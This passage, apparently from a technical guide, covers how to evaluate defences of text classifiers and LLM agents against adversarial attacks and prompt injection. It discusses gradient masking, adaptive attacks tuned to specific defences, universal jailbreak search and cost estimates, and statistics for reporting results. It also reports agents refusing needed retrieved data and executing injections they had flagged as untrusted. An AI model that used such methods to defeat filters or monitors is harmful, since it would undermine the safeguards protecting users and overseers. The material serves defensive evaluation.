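Developers can create the same illusion accidentally. Raina and colleagues tested DDi-AT, an adversarial training method they adapted from image research. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 56.5%, which would have made DDi-AT one of the best defences in their comparison. After recalibration, its accuracy was 18.4%, almost the same as the 17.8% for a classifier with no defence.

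The researchers traced the problem to gradient normalisation, a step that rescales every training update to the same size. Adding this step to ordinary training, with no adversarial examples, raised accuracy under TextFooler to 47.2%, but recalibration brought it down to 18.8%. The check did not penalise defences that lacked this problem. For classifiers trained with PGD, FreeLB, ASCC or data augmentation, but without gradient normalisation, recalibration changed accuracy under TextFooler by less than 0.1 points.

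High-temperature training appeared to improve accuracy under TextFooler by 38 points over ordinary training, to 56.6%. After recalibration, accuracy fell to 26.8%, so only about 8 points of that improvement were real.

This casts doubt on the 47.8% that Wang and Lin reported for the same method, because they do not describe recalibrating the scores before the attack. They trained at a temperature of 10, and Raina and colleagues measured 23.2% at that temperature after recalibration. The two studies' settings differed, but much of Wang and Lin's gain would probably disappear if someone repeated the attack with recalibrated scores.

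### Stored examples as a check on the attack

A fixed attack set would have exposed the low-temperature trick. Of 1,000 Rotten Tomatoes reviews, the original classifier would label about 890 correctly, and TextFooler would fool it on 712 of those. All 712 attack texts would also fool the overconfident version, because it makes the same predictions, but a new TextFooler attack on that version would succeed on only about 346 reviews.

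A re-run attack can adapt to the model under test, so it should normally succeed at least as often as texts stored from an earlier run. If the stored texts do better, the tester should suspect that the re-run's search is broken. The comparison is fair only if both runs use the same source texts, attack and limits, and the tester counts successes over all the source texts.

This check is less reliable when training has changed the model's predictions. Raina and colleagues tested the two trained defences on examples that had fooled an ordinary classifier. The table gives percentage accuracy under TextFooler. The stored-text figure for the low-temperature version follows from its identical predictions.

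| Classifier | Attack re-run as usual | Stored texts from an undefended classifier | Attack re-run after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 54.4 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| DDi-AT | 56.5 | 52.5 | 18.4 |
| High-temperature training | 56.6 | 46.9 | 26.8 |

For DDi-AT, the stored texts lowered accuracy slightly more than the new attack did. This was a warning that the new attack might have failed, but the stored texts still greatly understated the model's weakness. The warning was clearer with DeepWordBug, where accuracy was 48.5% on stored texts and 66.7% under a new attack. There was no warning with BAE, because accuracy was higher on the stored texts (48.9%) than under the new attack (39.2%). A tester who sees no warning still needs to recalibrate the scores.

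### Planting an example that the attack should find

A more direct check is to run the attack on a problem that is known to have a solution. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed such a test for image classifiers. It has four steps:

1. Keep the defended classifier, except for its last layer.
2. For each test image, generate random altered versions. Some stay well within the limit on how far the attacker may change the image, and others are exactly at the limit.
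3. Train a new last layer that puts the original and the lightly altered versions in one class and the versions at the limit in another. Every version at the limit is now an adversarial example for the original image.
4. Run the attack against this modified classifier and count how often it finds an adversarial example.

An attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of those evaluations failed. Stronger attacks broke all 13 defences, either before the study or in it.

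In one test, the attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of the images. The evaluation code had let part of the network keep changing during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and increased the number of search steps from 20 to 75, and the attack then found an adversarial example for every image. Against the actual defence, the corrected attack reduced accuracy from the published 60.15% to 1%.

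Detectors need two versions of the test, because the attack has to both fool the classifier and avoid detection. The first version plants an example that the detector doesn't flag. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass, since the detector may flag very little in the modified task. The second version therefore reverses the goal, so the attack must find an example that the detector does flag. One published attack scored 26% and 63% on the two versions. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 99% and reduced the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

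Passing the test doesn't prove that an attack is good enough, because two flawed evaluations passed it. In one, the planted examples were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. The tester should also run a random search with about the same number of attempts and check that the attack does much better. In the other, the attack tried to change the classifier's prediction even when it was already wrong, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test couldn't reveal this because the modified classifier labels every example correctly before the attack.

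### Planted examples in text

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023). They had tried two existing attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, an open chatbot trained to avoid toxic output. Even when the attacks could freely choose 30 tokens, neither made Vicuna produce the targeted toxic words more than 8% of the time. The researchers wanted to know whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak.

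The researchers built the test on GPT-2, an older and smaller model, to reduce the computation needed. GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but if the text before it is "The first name [", the model is likely to produce a closing bracket instead. The researchers tried up to a million short pieces of text before words like this and recorded the rare outputs. The attack then had to find any text that produced the same rare output. They knew a solution always existed because they had already found one by brute force.

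ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, ARCA solved 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%. Carlini and colleagues concluded that the failure of these attacks against Vicuna was not evidence of robustness, and predicted that better attacks would succeed. GCG, which appeared later that year, got Vicuna to comply with most harmful requests.

A tester can check an attack on a text classifier by trying every possible edit in a small problem. If a review has 20 words, each with ten allowed substitutes, and the attack can change at most two words, there are 20 × 10 = 200 ways to change one word and 190 × 100 = 19,000 ways to change two, so the tester can try all 19,200 versions. If 300 of 500 such reviews have at least one version that fools the classifier and the attack finds one for only 120 of them, it fails on 60% of the reviews where it could have succeeded. This doesn't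 show how the attack performs on longer texts, where the search is harder, but a high failure rate on the small problem is a good reason to distrust the larger test.

### Failed searches in recent tests of language models

Several searches in tests from 2026 missed weaknesses in defended language models. In the *SecOPD* experiments, the basic adaptive attack on Meta-SecAlign succeeded less often than fixed templates, and so did Liu and colleagues' adaptive attack on the Segment filter in their own tests. These results were enough to show that both searches were weak.

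The *RAISED* runs in which PISmith never earned a reward resemble an attack on an overconfident classifier, because every attempt gets the same response and nothing indicates which ones came close. But a robust model would also give the attacker no reward, so these runs don't show whether the search failed or the model is robust.

Running the attack on the undefended model first can help narrow down why it fails. If it fails there too, the problem is probably in the attack or the test setup. If it fails only against the defended model, the tester still has to find out whether the defence removed the adversarial examples or only made them harder to find.

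### Other signs of a failed search

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of gradient masking in image classifiers. The table adapts four of them to text and adds three others.

| Sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| Allowing many more edits doesn't raise the success rate | The attack can still use every edit it could before, and many new ones |
| The attack on a classifier fails even with no limit on edits | It could replace the whole text with one from another class |
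| Random edits succeed more often than a guided search | The guidance may be pointing the search in the wrong direction |
| An attack that sees only labels beats one that also sees confidence scores | The extra information should help |
| Most failed attempts reach the query limit | The search stopped before it had finished |
| Confidence stays close to 100%, or equal for every label, whatever the edit | The search can't tell which edits help |
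| Results vary widely between training runs | Some runs may have produced a model that hides the signal |

The last sign appeared in one version of DDi-AT. Its accuracy under PWWS averaged 50.6% but varied by about 21 points either way between training runs. After recalibration, the average fell to 28.1% and the variation to about 2 points.

The query limit is easy to overlook because a result table usually gives only the final accuracy. If an attack fails on 500 of 1,000 texts and reaches the limit on 450 of those, the tester should raise the limit for those 450 and run the attack again. If the attack stopped before reaching the limit on most of the 500, a higher limit won't help, and the tester should check whether the confidence scores were changing at all.

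Some of these checks can run automatically. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) propose six indicators that monitor a gradient-based attack while it runs, and a fix for each kind of failure. They tried the indicators on more than 15 models. The indicators would not apply directly to attacks that don't use gradients, such as TextFooler.

A defence can also mask its gradients without showing any of the five original signs. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise researchers for treating the list as a conclusive test, especially for defences that add random noise to the network. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the signs might not cover every case.

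## Building a test that adapts to the defence

An attack that broke earlier defences may fail against a new one only because nobody tuned it for that defence. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise developers to ask what attack could defeat their defence, and then to try everything that might work. They say a defence must also survive attacks that weren't adapted to it, but they consider this very weak evidence on its own. Their guide deals mostly with image classifiers, but the advice applies equally to text.

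### Writing down what the attacker wants, knows and can spend

The tester begins with a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. For an agent that pays invoices, it might contain these points:

- Goal: make the agent send money to an account the user didn't choose.
- Knowledge: how the filter and the agent work, but not their parameters.
- Capabilities: write any text in one invoice, but not change the user's request or the agent's own instructions.
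- Budget: 200 attempts per invoice against a private copy of the system.
- Success: the money leaves the account before the filter raises an alarm.

Without limits on the attacker, a claim of robustness either can't be tested or is trivially false, because an attacker with unlimited powers could tamper with the model. An attack refutes the claim only if it stays within those limits. For example, if a developer promises protection only against changes to up to 10% of the words, an attack that changes 30% is worth reporting but doesn't refute the promise.

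The attacker should also know the defence's design, an assumption that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. A defence may still depend on a small secret, such as an encryption key, but Carlini and colleagues require that the developer can easily replace the secret and that an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. They see no justification for testing against an attacker who is unaware of the defence.

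Success also needs a careful definition, because an attack can partly succeed. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested agents that browse websites using screenshots. They recorded separately whether an agent reached the attacker's page, interacted with it, and completed the attacker's goal, such as entering a password. For defences that could raise an alarm, they counted a goal only if the agent completed it before any alarm.

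The adaptive attacker knew each defence's inputs, instructions and decision rules, and could revise a page for up to ten rounds. On average, the attacks achieved their final goal 91.87% of the time against agents that saw only screenshots, and 91.99% against agents that also received a list of the page's buttons and links. The attacker started from the same pages as the fixed test, so the choice of pages can't explain a difference between the two tests.

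### Aiming the search at the defence

The next task is to identify the signal that the defence relies on. He and colleagues did this for seven defences against prompt injection in a June 2026 study. Prompt-based defences depend on the model respecting the markers around untrusted text. Filters depend on features of the text that their classifier learned. Data Sentinel and MELON look for a change in the model's behaviour that signals an injection, and trained models such as Meta-SecAlign depend on patterns in their training attacks. He and colleagues argue that all seven share the weakness of checking whether the retrieved text looks or acts like an injection, instead of whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request.

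The signal determines what the search has to include.

| Kind of defence | What its decision depends on | What the search has to include |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that flags text | A score compared with a threshold | The filter's verdict as well as the model's answer |
| Filter that rewrites text | The text after rewriting | The rewriting step, on every attempt |
| Vote over randomly altered copies | The balance of many predictions | Enough repeated runs to average out the randomness |
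| Comparison of two runs of an agent | The agent's actions in both runs | Both runs |
| Model trained on attacks | Patterns learned from those attacks | Kinds of attack absent from the training data |

The search for adversarial texts should run against the whole defended system. Suppose a tester finds 100 texts that fool a classifier, then adds a filter that blocks 95 of them. That 95% may overstate the protection, because the search was run without the filter. If an attempt counts as a success only when the text passes the filter and also fools the classifier, the search may find many more than five.

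An adaptive attacker also needs useful feedback. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tested one attacker that could see only the system's answers, which didn't show clearly whether an injection had worked. Shkolnikov therefore gave it another model to judge each attempt. A real attacker would have to build such a judge, so the test is harder for the defence than real conditions would be.

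### Raising the budget and deciding when to stop

Success rates at several query budgets show whether the attacker was still making progress when the search ended. Suppose a search succeeds on 30 of 100 cases within 50 queries, 42 within 100, 47 within 200 and 48 within 400. The last doubling added only one success, so a longer search of the same kind probably won't add many. A tester who had stopped at 50 queries would have reported 30%. One run with the largest budget gives the rate at every smaller budget too, if the tester records the query at which the attack first succeeded on each case.

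A level curve can also mean that the search is stuck, so the tester should try a different kind of attack on the 52 remaining cases. Random attempts are a poor substitute for a guided search when failures are rare. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion inputs, where a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

People should try to break the defence too. They have beaten automated search in a public contest, and they did much better in tests by FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group. Its July 2026 report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimates the cost of finding a "universal" jailbreak for each of four leading models. A jailbreak counts as universal if it works on at least 75% of harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from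 public sources, and tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that one experienced tester put together.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among the expert's 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's combinations were 12 times as likely to work on Grok as those from random search, and 26 times as likely on Gemini. Both approaches mostly exploited the same weak points, and their success rates had a correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairings of these two models with five domains. Random search therefore showed where the models were weak but underestimated how weak they were.

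At least some of the people testing a defence should have no stake in it. Developers who have spent months on a defence can easily believe in it, especially once the standard attacks have failed. Citing a 2020 study of adaptive attacks by Tramèr and colleagues, Shkolnikov accepts that a defence has met only a minimum standard if its own developers couldn't break it, and invites others to attack the system.

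The tester should write the stopping rule before starting. For example, the test might end once 20 of 100 cases have failed, because that is already too many for the product, and otherwise continue until the success rates of two different kinds of attack have levelled off. Without a rule, testers may be tempted to stop when the result looks good. They will also want to adjust the attack as they learn about the defence, and they should do this on practice cases that don't count towards the final score.

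### A worked example with six adaptive attacks

The study by He and colleagues follows much of this procedure. Their attacker can write anything in the data an agent retrieves, but can't change the user's request, the agent's instructions or the model. The attacker may know every technical detail of the defence except secret credentials, and can revise the injection after seeing how the agent responds.

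The researchers tested an undefended agent and seven defences, using two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran five fixed attacks and six adaptive ones. Three of the adaptive attacks (TAP, Strategy and Genetic Search) use a language model to rewrite injections, while AutoInject, RL-Hammer and PISmith train an attacker model for each case. Genetic Search can run the agent up to 200 times per case, AutoInject up to 260 times, and RL-Hammer and PISmith up to 80 times each.

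The table gives results for Qwen in per cent. The attack success rates (ASRs) are for whichever fixed or adaptive attack did best against each defence. The user-task column is an average over the six adaptive attacks. RETA is the researchers' own defence.

| Defence | Highest ASR, fixed | Highest ASR, adaptive | User tasks completed, adaptive attacks | User tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
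| None | 46.2 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 61.9 |
| Spotlighting | 45.7 | 52.5 | 62.1 | 57.7 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 25.5 | 27.5 | 65.0 | 60.8 |
| Prompt Guard | 31.2 | 57.5 | 56.7 | 63.9 |
| PIGuard | 5.7 | 50.0 | 65.4 | 63.9 |
| Data Sentinel | 33.6 | 50.0 | 66.3 | 57.7 |
| MELON | 6.0 | 30.0 | 59.6 | 54.6 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 4.5 | 25.0 | 69.2 | 64.9 |
| RETA | 3.3 | 7.5 | 55.8 | 60.8 |

For the seven existing defences, the average of the highest attack success rates rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama, it rose from 12.4% to 23.9%.

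### How much of the gap comes from the choice of cases

The average for the fixed attacks covers 420 AgentDojo cases, while the average for the adaptive attacks covers only 40 of those, to save computation. Genetic Search needs up to 8,000 runs of the agent per defence for 40 cases, and would need up to 84,000 for all 420. For each model, the researchers chose cases in which at least one of six simple templates had already hijacked the undefended agent. These templates were separate from the five fixed attacks in the test.

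The choice of the 40 cases could produce a gap by itself. Suppose a fixed attack succeeds in 84 of the 420 cases, or 20%. If 24 of those 84 are among the chosen 40, the same attack would succeed in 60% of the chosen cases without adapting to the defence.

The fair comparison is between fixed and adaptive attacks on the same 40 cases. The paper's appendices list every attack's score, but they give the fixed attacks' scores only for the full set of 420 cases. Because that set includes the 40, the researchers could calculate the fixed attacks' scores on the 40 from their existing runs.

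The undefended agent offers a partial check, since cases that are easier to attack should raise its attack success rate (ASR) too. Its highest ASR rose by 11.3 points, from 46.2% to 57.5%, compared with an average rise of 20.1 points for the seven defences. In the fixed test, PIGuard reduced the undefended agent's ASR by 88%, MELON by 87% and Meta-SecAlign by 90%. In the adaptive test, they reduced it by 13%, 48% and 57%. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching did less well in the fixed test but lost none of their effect in the adaptive one.

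Case selection could still explain more of this than it seems to. PIGuard's 5.7% is 24 of 420 cases, and its 50.0% is 20 of 40. If 20 of those 24 cases were in the chosen set, PIGuard would have scored 50% there under the fixed attack as well. That would be a remarkable coincidence, because the researchers chose the cases using other templates and an agent without PIGuard. Other studies have also broken PIGuard with adaptive attacks. Adaptation probably caused most of the decline in the defences that had looked best, but the 20-point average is not a reliable measure of its effect.

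The choice of cases also reveals a weakness in the searches. In each of the 40 cases, at least one of the six simple templates had hijacked the undefended agent. Genetic Search, the most successful adaptive attack, hijacked the same agent in only 23 of them, and in 14 of the 40 chosen for Llama. An attacker who tried the six templates in turn would have done better. These cases work like the planted examples that testers use to check an attack. A stronger test would start the search from the known templates and count a case as broken if any attack succeeds.

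### The result for the researchers' own defence

RETA trains an agent to reason before each action. The agent must point out anything in the retrieved data meant to redirect it and check that its planned action follows from the user's request alone. He and colleagues report that RETA keeps the success rate of every attack below 10%, and none of the six adaptive attacks exceeded 7.5% on Qwen or 5.0% on Llama.

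The 7.5% is three successes in 40 cases, so the true rate for that attack could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 20%. It also covers only one attack. On Qwen, the six attacks succeeded seven times in total, so an attacker who tried all six would have succeeded in between three and seven of the 40 cases, or 7.5% to 17.5%. On Llama, the range is 5% to 22.5%.

The strongest search, Genetic Search, wasn't tailored to RETA either. The instructions He and colleagues print for it describe a defended agent and what the attacker can observe, but not which defence is in place or how it works. The search could learn from the agent's responses, so it did more than replay stored texts. But by a strict definition it was a re-run attack, because nobody designed it around RETA's reasoning step. When other researchers gave their search a description of the defence MELON, the search's success rate rose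 considerably.

RETA still did better than the other defences under the same attacks on Qwen. In 240 runs (six attacks on each of 40 cases), it allowed seven successes, compared with 30 for Meta-SecAlign. On Llama, RETA allowed nine and Meta-SecAlign 12, a difference that could easily be chance. Under adaptive attack on Qwen, the agent completed fewer user tasks with RETA than with Meta-SecAlign (55.8% compared with 69.2%). He and colleagues found that the agent sometimes refused to use retrieved data that the user's task required. In some of the successful attacks, the agent correctly described the injection as untrusted but carried it out anyway.

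### Measuring cost instead of success

With enough attempts, an attacker may eventually beat most defences, so measuring how much a success costs can be more useful than asking whether one is possible. FAR.AI's leaderboard measures this cost for jailbreaks. The cost of finding a universal jailbreak is particularly relevant because the attacker pays it only once. If finding one costs $278 and the attacker uses it for 1,000 requests, the search adds about 28 cents to the cost of each request.

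The report models an attacker who works through candidate jailbreaks one at a time. The attacker tries each on eight harmful requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and tests the rest on 103 requests to confirm that they are reliable. The expected cost is roughly

c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × n × d,

where c is the price of one attempt, s is the share of candidates that pass the quick check, and n is the average number of candidates the attacker goes through before one is confirmed. The factor d is 1 if the successful jailbreaks are all different, and larger if many are variations on one idea, since a model with ten separate weaknesses is easier to break than a model with one. The quick check saves a lot of money. If 10% of candidates pass it, the attacker needs an average of 17.5 attempts per candidate instead of 103.

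The report calculates its headline figures more simply, dividing the total spent on testing a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This gives about $58 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found none for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, where they estimate a cost of more than $14,200.

The dollar amounts depend heavily on the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, gives $24 for cyber security and calls it Grok's weakest domain. The step-by-step model gives $206, which makes cyber security the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed. An attacker who skipped the quick check would pay $954. But the order of the models stayed the same at every setting the researchers tried.

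The $14,200 figure for the two strongest models reflects the limit of the test, not a measured cost of breaking them. It is based on a statistical rule that if none of 1,000 random candidates works, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would. The same figure appears for Grok and Gemini in biology, where random search also found no universal jailbreak. We can't tell from these results whether Claude's safeguards are stronger than Grok's in biology, or whether breaking Claude would cost $15,000 or $15 million.

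All these costs are for fixed attacks. FAR.AI left out methods that revise a jailbreak in response to the target model, because they were too expensive to run at this scale. FAR.AI acknowledges that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. An adaptive attacker might therefore break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than $14,200. The estimates also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and include only the price of model queries, not anyone's time.

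### Guarantees over a stated set of edits

A certified defence offers a proof instead of a failed search. If A(x) is the stated set of edited versions of a text x, the proof establishes that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in A(x).

This guarantee holds however clever the attack is and however many queries it makes. For a very short text, a tester can get the same guarantee by trying every version. The 20-word review, for example, had 19,200 versions when the attacker could change up to two words. Certified defences use mathematical shortcuts when there are too many versions to check one by one.

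The guarantee covers only the versions in the set, so an attack from outside the set can succeed without contradicting the proof. Allowing a third change to the same review adds 1,140,000 versions, any of which might fool the classifier. A typo, a reordered sentence or a synonym that isn't on the list might also fool it.

Proofs and attacks complement each other, because a proof gives a lower bound on a classifier's accuracy under the best possible attack and an actual attack gives an upper bound. Suppose a classifier gets 620 of 1,000 texts right after an attack that stays within the set of allowed changes, and a proof shows that it would classify 400 of the texts correctly under any attack within that set. Its accuracy under the best possible attack within the set is then between 40% and 62%. A stronger attack can lower the upper bound, and a better proof can raise the lower one. If an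 attack within the set ever succeeds on one of the 400, there is a mistake in the proof or the code.

A guarantee can also cover whole documents. Shkolnikov describes RobustRAG, a defence for systems that answer questions from retrieved passages. It processes the passages in separate groups and combines the results, which guarantees a minimum answer quality as long as the attacker has corrupted no more than a certain number of passages. For example, in a simple vote where seven of ten passages support one answer and three support another, an attacker who controls one passage can change the vote to six against four without changing the answer. With two passages, the attacker can force a tie. The guarantee in this example therefore covers only one corrupted passage, and it offers little protection if an attacker can easily plant several.

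### A guarantee that adaptive attacks left intact

Shkolnikov's own system proves a property of an agent's actions rather than its answers. Ordinary program code gives each input a trust level based on its source. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web content. When the system combines inputs, the result takes the lowest level among them. The system carries out an action only if the inputs that control the action reach a set level. Labelling a web page as operator instructions can't raise its trust level, because the code ignores the page's text when it assigns levels.

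Shkolnikov checked all 8,729 configurations up to a certain number of inputs and found none in which untrusted text could authorise an action or change the operator's task. The result extends to any number of inputs because adding another input can never raise the lowest level.

The system also tries to keep injections from affecting the text of its answers, but this part has no proof. It removes commands from untrusted text and labels each source before the model writes its answer. Against fixed attacks, this raised the share of injections resisted from 27% to 94%. Shkolnikov then ran adaptive attacks, each in 30 scenarios. One attacker had a reconstructed copy of the component that removes commands, and another saw only the system's answers. The system resisted 87% of the injections from each. With 30 scenarios, the true figure could be from 70% to 95%, so the drop from 94% may be due to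 chance.

None of the adaptive attacks caused an unauthorised action, but the test included only 12 attempts to cause one. That would be weak evidence by itself, because if each attempt had a one-in-five chance of succeeding, all 12 would still fail about 7% of the time. Confidence in the defence comes from the proof, which the attacks served to check.

The proof assumes that the operator labels every source correctly and that nobody has tampered with the code that checks the levels or carries out actions. It does not cover whether the answers are accurate. In one of the failures, an injection made the system answer a request for a summary with a haiku. That is harmless, but a false statement might lead the reader to take an action that the system would have blocked. When Shkolnikov planted false facts in the sources, the system kept them out of its answers 82% of the time, compared with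 67% for the unprotected model, but the test was too small to show that the difference was real.

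## Reporting the result and judging someone else's

A thorough test produces many success rates, one for each combination of defence, attack and budget. Whoever writes the report has to combine these rates and say how far the result applies beyond the cases tested.

### Combining several attacks

Suppose two defences face the same three attacks on the same 100 texts. All three attacks succeed against defence A on the same 20 texts. They succeed against defence B on 10, 12 and 14 texts, with no overlap.

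| Defence | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average | Highest single attack | At least one attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 10% | 12% | 14% | 12% | 14% | 36% |

B looks safer on average, and also if the tester reports only the most successful attack. But someone who can try all three attacks on each text will succeed on 36 texts against B and only 20 against A. The last column is the worst case per text. If s_j(x) is 1 when attack j succeeds on text x and 0 when it fails, the worst case per text is

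average over x of [ max over j of s_j(x) ].

The worst case per text can't be lower than the rate for the best single attack, or higher than the sum of the rates for all the attacks. When a paper reports each attack separately, readers can use these limits to estimate the worst case. Readers should also check what a paper means by "worst case". In *PIPETTE*, He and colleagues use the term for the highest of three attack success rates, so the worst case per task could be higher than the figures they report.

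An average also depends on which attacks the tester includes. Adding two attacks that never work would cut A's average from 20% to 12%, but wouldn't change its worst case per text. The worst case is biased too, because it can rise but never fall as the tester adds attacks, and a judge's false alarms accumulate along with the real successes. It is therefore a fair comparison only if the defences face the same attacks with the same budgets.

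### Repeated attempts

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^K gives the chance of at least one success in K attempts with success rate p, but it assumes that the attempts are independent, which real ones rarely are. VentureBeat reports results from the February 2026 system card (a developer's safety report on a model) for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The formula would give 95% after 15 attempts and almost exactly 100% after 200, but the measured figure after 200 was 78.6%.

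The likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attempt succeeds 40% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. The average success rate for one attempt is 20%, so the formula gives 99% after 20 attempts. The true figure cannot exceed 50%, however many attempts the attacker makes.

The formula can also underestimate the rate, because an attacker who learns from each failure may do better on later attempts. Testers should therefore measure the rate at several values of K instead of calculating it from the first attempt. Opus 4.6's resistance to prompt injection also varied with the setting, so no single number describes it. Extra safeguards reduced the rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, and in a restricted coding environment no attack succeeded in 200 attempts even without the extra safeguards.

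### What zero successes can show

In the Auto Mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of user approval, and separate probes look for injections in the material the agent reads. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 runs succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in Auto Mode, and the result was the same for two other Claude models.

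An observed rate of 0.00% doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n.

For 720 runs, the bound is about 0.4%. But the ten runs of a scenario repeat the same attack on the same task. If they always end the same way, the test has only 72 independent results, and the bound is about 4%.

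The truth may lie in between. With m runs per scenario, and a correlation of ρ between the outcomes of runs of the same scenario, n runs are worth roughly

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, the 720 runs are worth about 131, and the bound is 2.3%. The zeros can't reveal ρ, because every run had the same outcome, so 4% is the safer bound to report.

Results from a weaker system could help estimate ρ. In the same test, attacks succeeded in 42 of 720 runs (5.83%) against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in the coding agent Codex with a similar automatic reviewer. Those successes could have come from 42 different scenarios or from as few as five. If they came from five, repeating the scenarios added little information.

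The test is also weak evidence of how much protection Auto Mode adds. With permission checks turned off and no additional safeguards, the success rate against Anthropic's latest models averaged 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it equals about two successes in 2,160 runs. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test measured how well they transferred to newer models, and most no longer worked even without Auto Mode.

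Both bounds apply only to scenarios like the 72 in the test, and neither covers newly designed attacks. According to Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported attacks in August 2026 that were designed for Claude Code with Opus 5 in Auto Mode. They made it run an attacker's code in three of five runs for two versions and four of five for a third.

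These samples are very small, as Rehberger pointed out. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) gives the success rate as 80%, but that is the highest of the three results. But five runs are enough to show that the 4% bound doesn't apply to this attack. If its true success rate were 4%, fewer than one in 1,000 five-run tests would produce three or more successes.

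The two tests measured different things, so their results are compatible. Trajectory Labs estimated how often a fixed group of attacks would work, while Rehberger showed that at least one effective attack existed. His result doesn't show how many ideas he tried first, or what share of new attacks would succeed. But an attacker needs only one attack that works, so Rehberger's result matters more than the 720 failures to anyone deciding whether to trust Auto Mode with untrusted web pages.

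Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Its own announcement had acknowledged that Auto Mode does not eliminate risk, and recommended that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The evidence from Trajectory Labs would support a claim like this:

> In July 2026, 72 injection scenarios optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, each run ten times, all failed against Claude Code v2.1.205 with Opus 5 in Auto Mode. The true success rate for similar scenarios is probably below 4%. The test did not include attacks adapted to Opus 5.

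### Whether 19 against 11 is a reliable difference

In the *PIPETTE* experiments, attacks hijacked the agent trained on the larger collection of injections in 19 of 40 tasks and the agent trained on the smaller collection in 11. If the two agents had faced separate samples of 40 tasks, this difference of 20 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 21 points, so it would fall just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance.

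Both agents faced the same 40 tasks, so the results are paired. Only the tasks on which one agent was hijacked and the other resisted are evidence about which is safer. Let b be the number of tasks on which only the first agent was hijacked, and c the number on which only the second was. The totals give the difference, b − c = 8, but not the values of b and c.

If the agents were equally vulnerable, each of these b + c tasks would be as likely to favour one agent as the other. The p-value is the chance, in that case, of a split at least this uneven in either direction. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

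| Only the first agent hijacked (b) | Only the second hijacked (c) | Both hijacked | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 11 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 | 0.04 |
| 11 | 3 | 8 | 0.06 |
| 14 | 6 | 5 | 0.12 |
| 19 | 11 | 0 | 0.20 |

The same totals can therefore be strong or weak evidence. The difference is significant only if the second agent alone was hijacked in at most two tasks. If the agents' failures were unrelated, both would be hijacked in about five tasks, and the p-value would be about 0.12. Failures probably overlap more than that, because some tasks are easier to attack, but the totals don't show by how much.

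Each total comes from whichever of three attacks did best against that agent, so the 19 and the 11 may come from different attacks. Even a significant result would apply only to these two trained agents. To compare the tools that produced the training data, researchers would need to train several agents on each collection.

Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the larger collections did worse in three of the four setups. This is weak support, because even if collection size made no difference, the larger collections would do worse in at least three of four comparisons 31% of the time.

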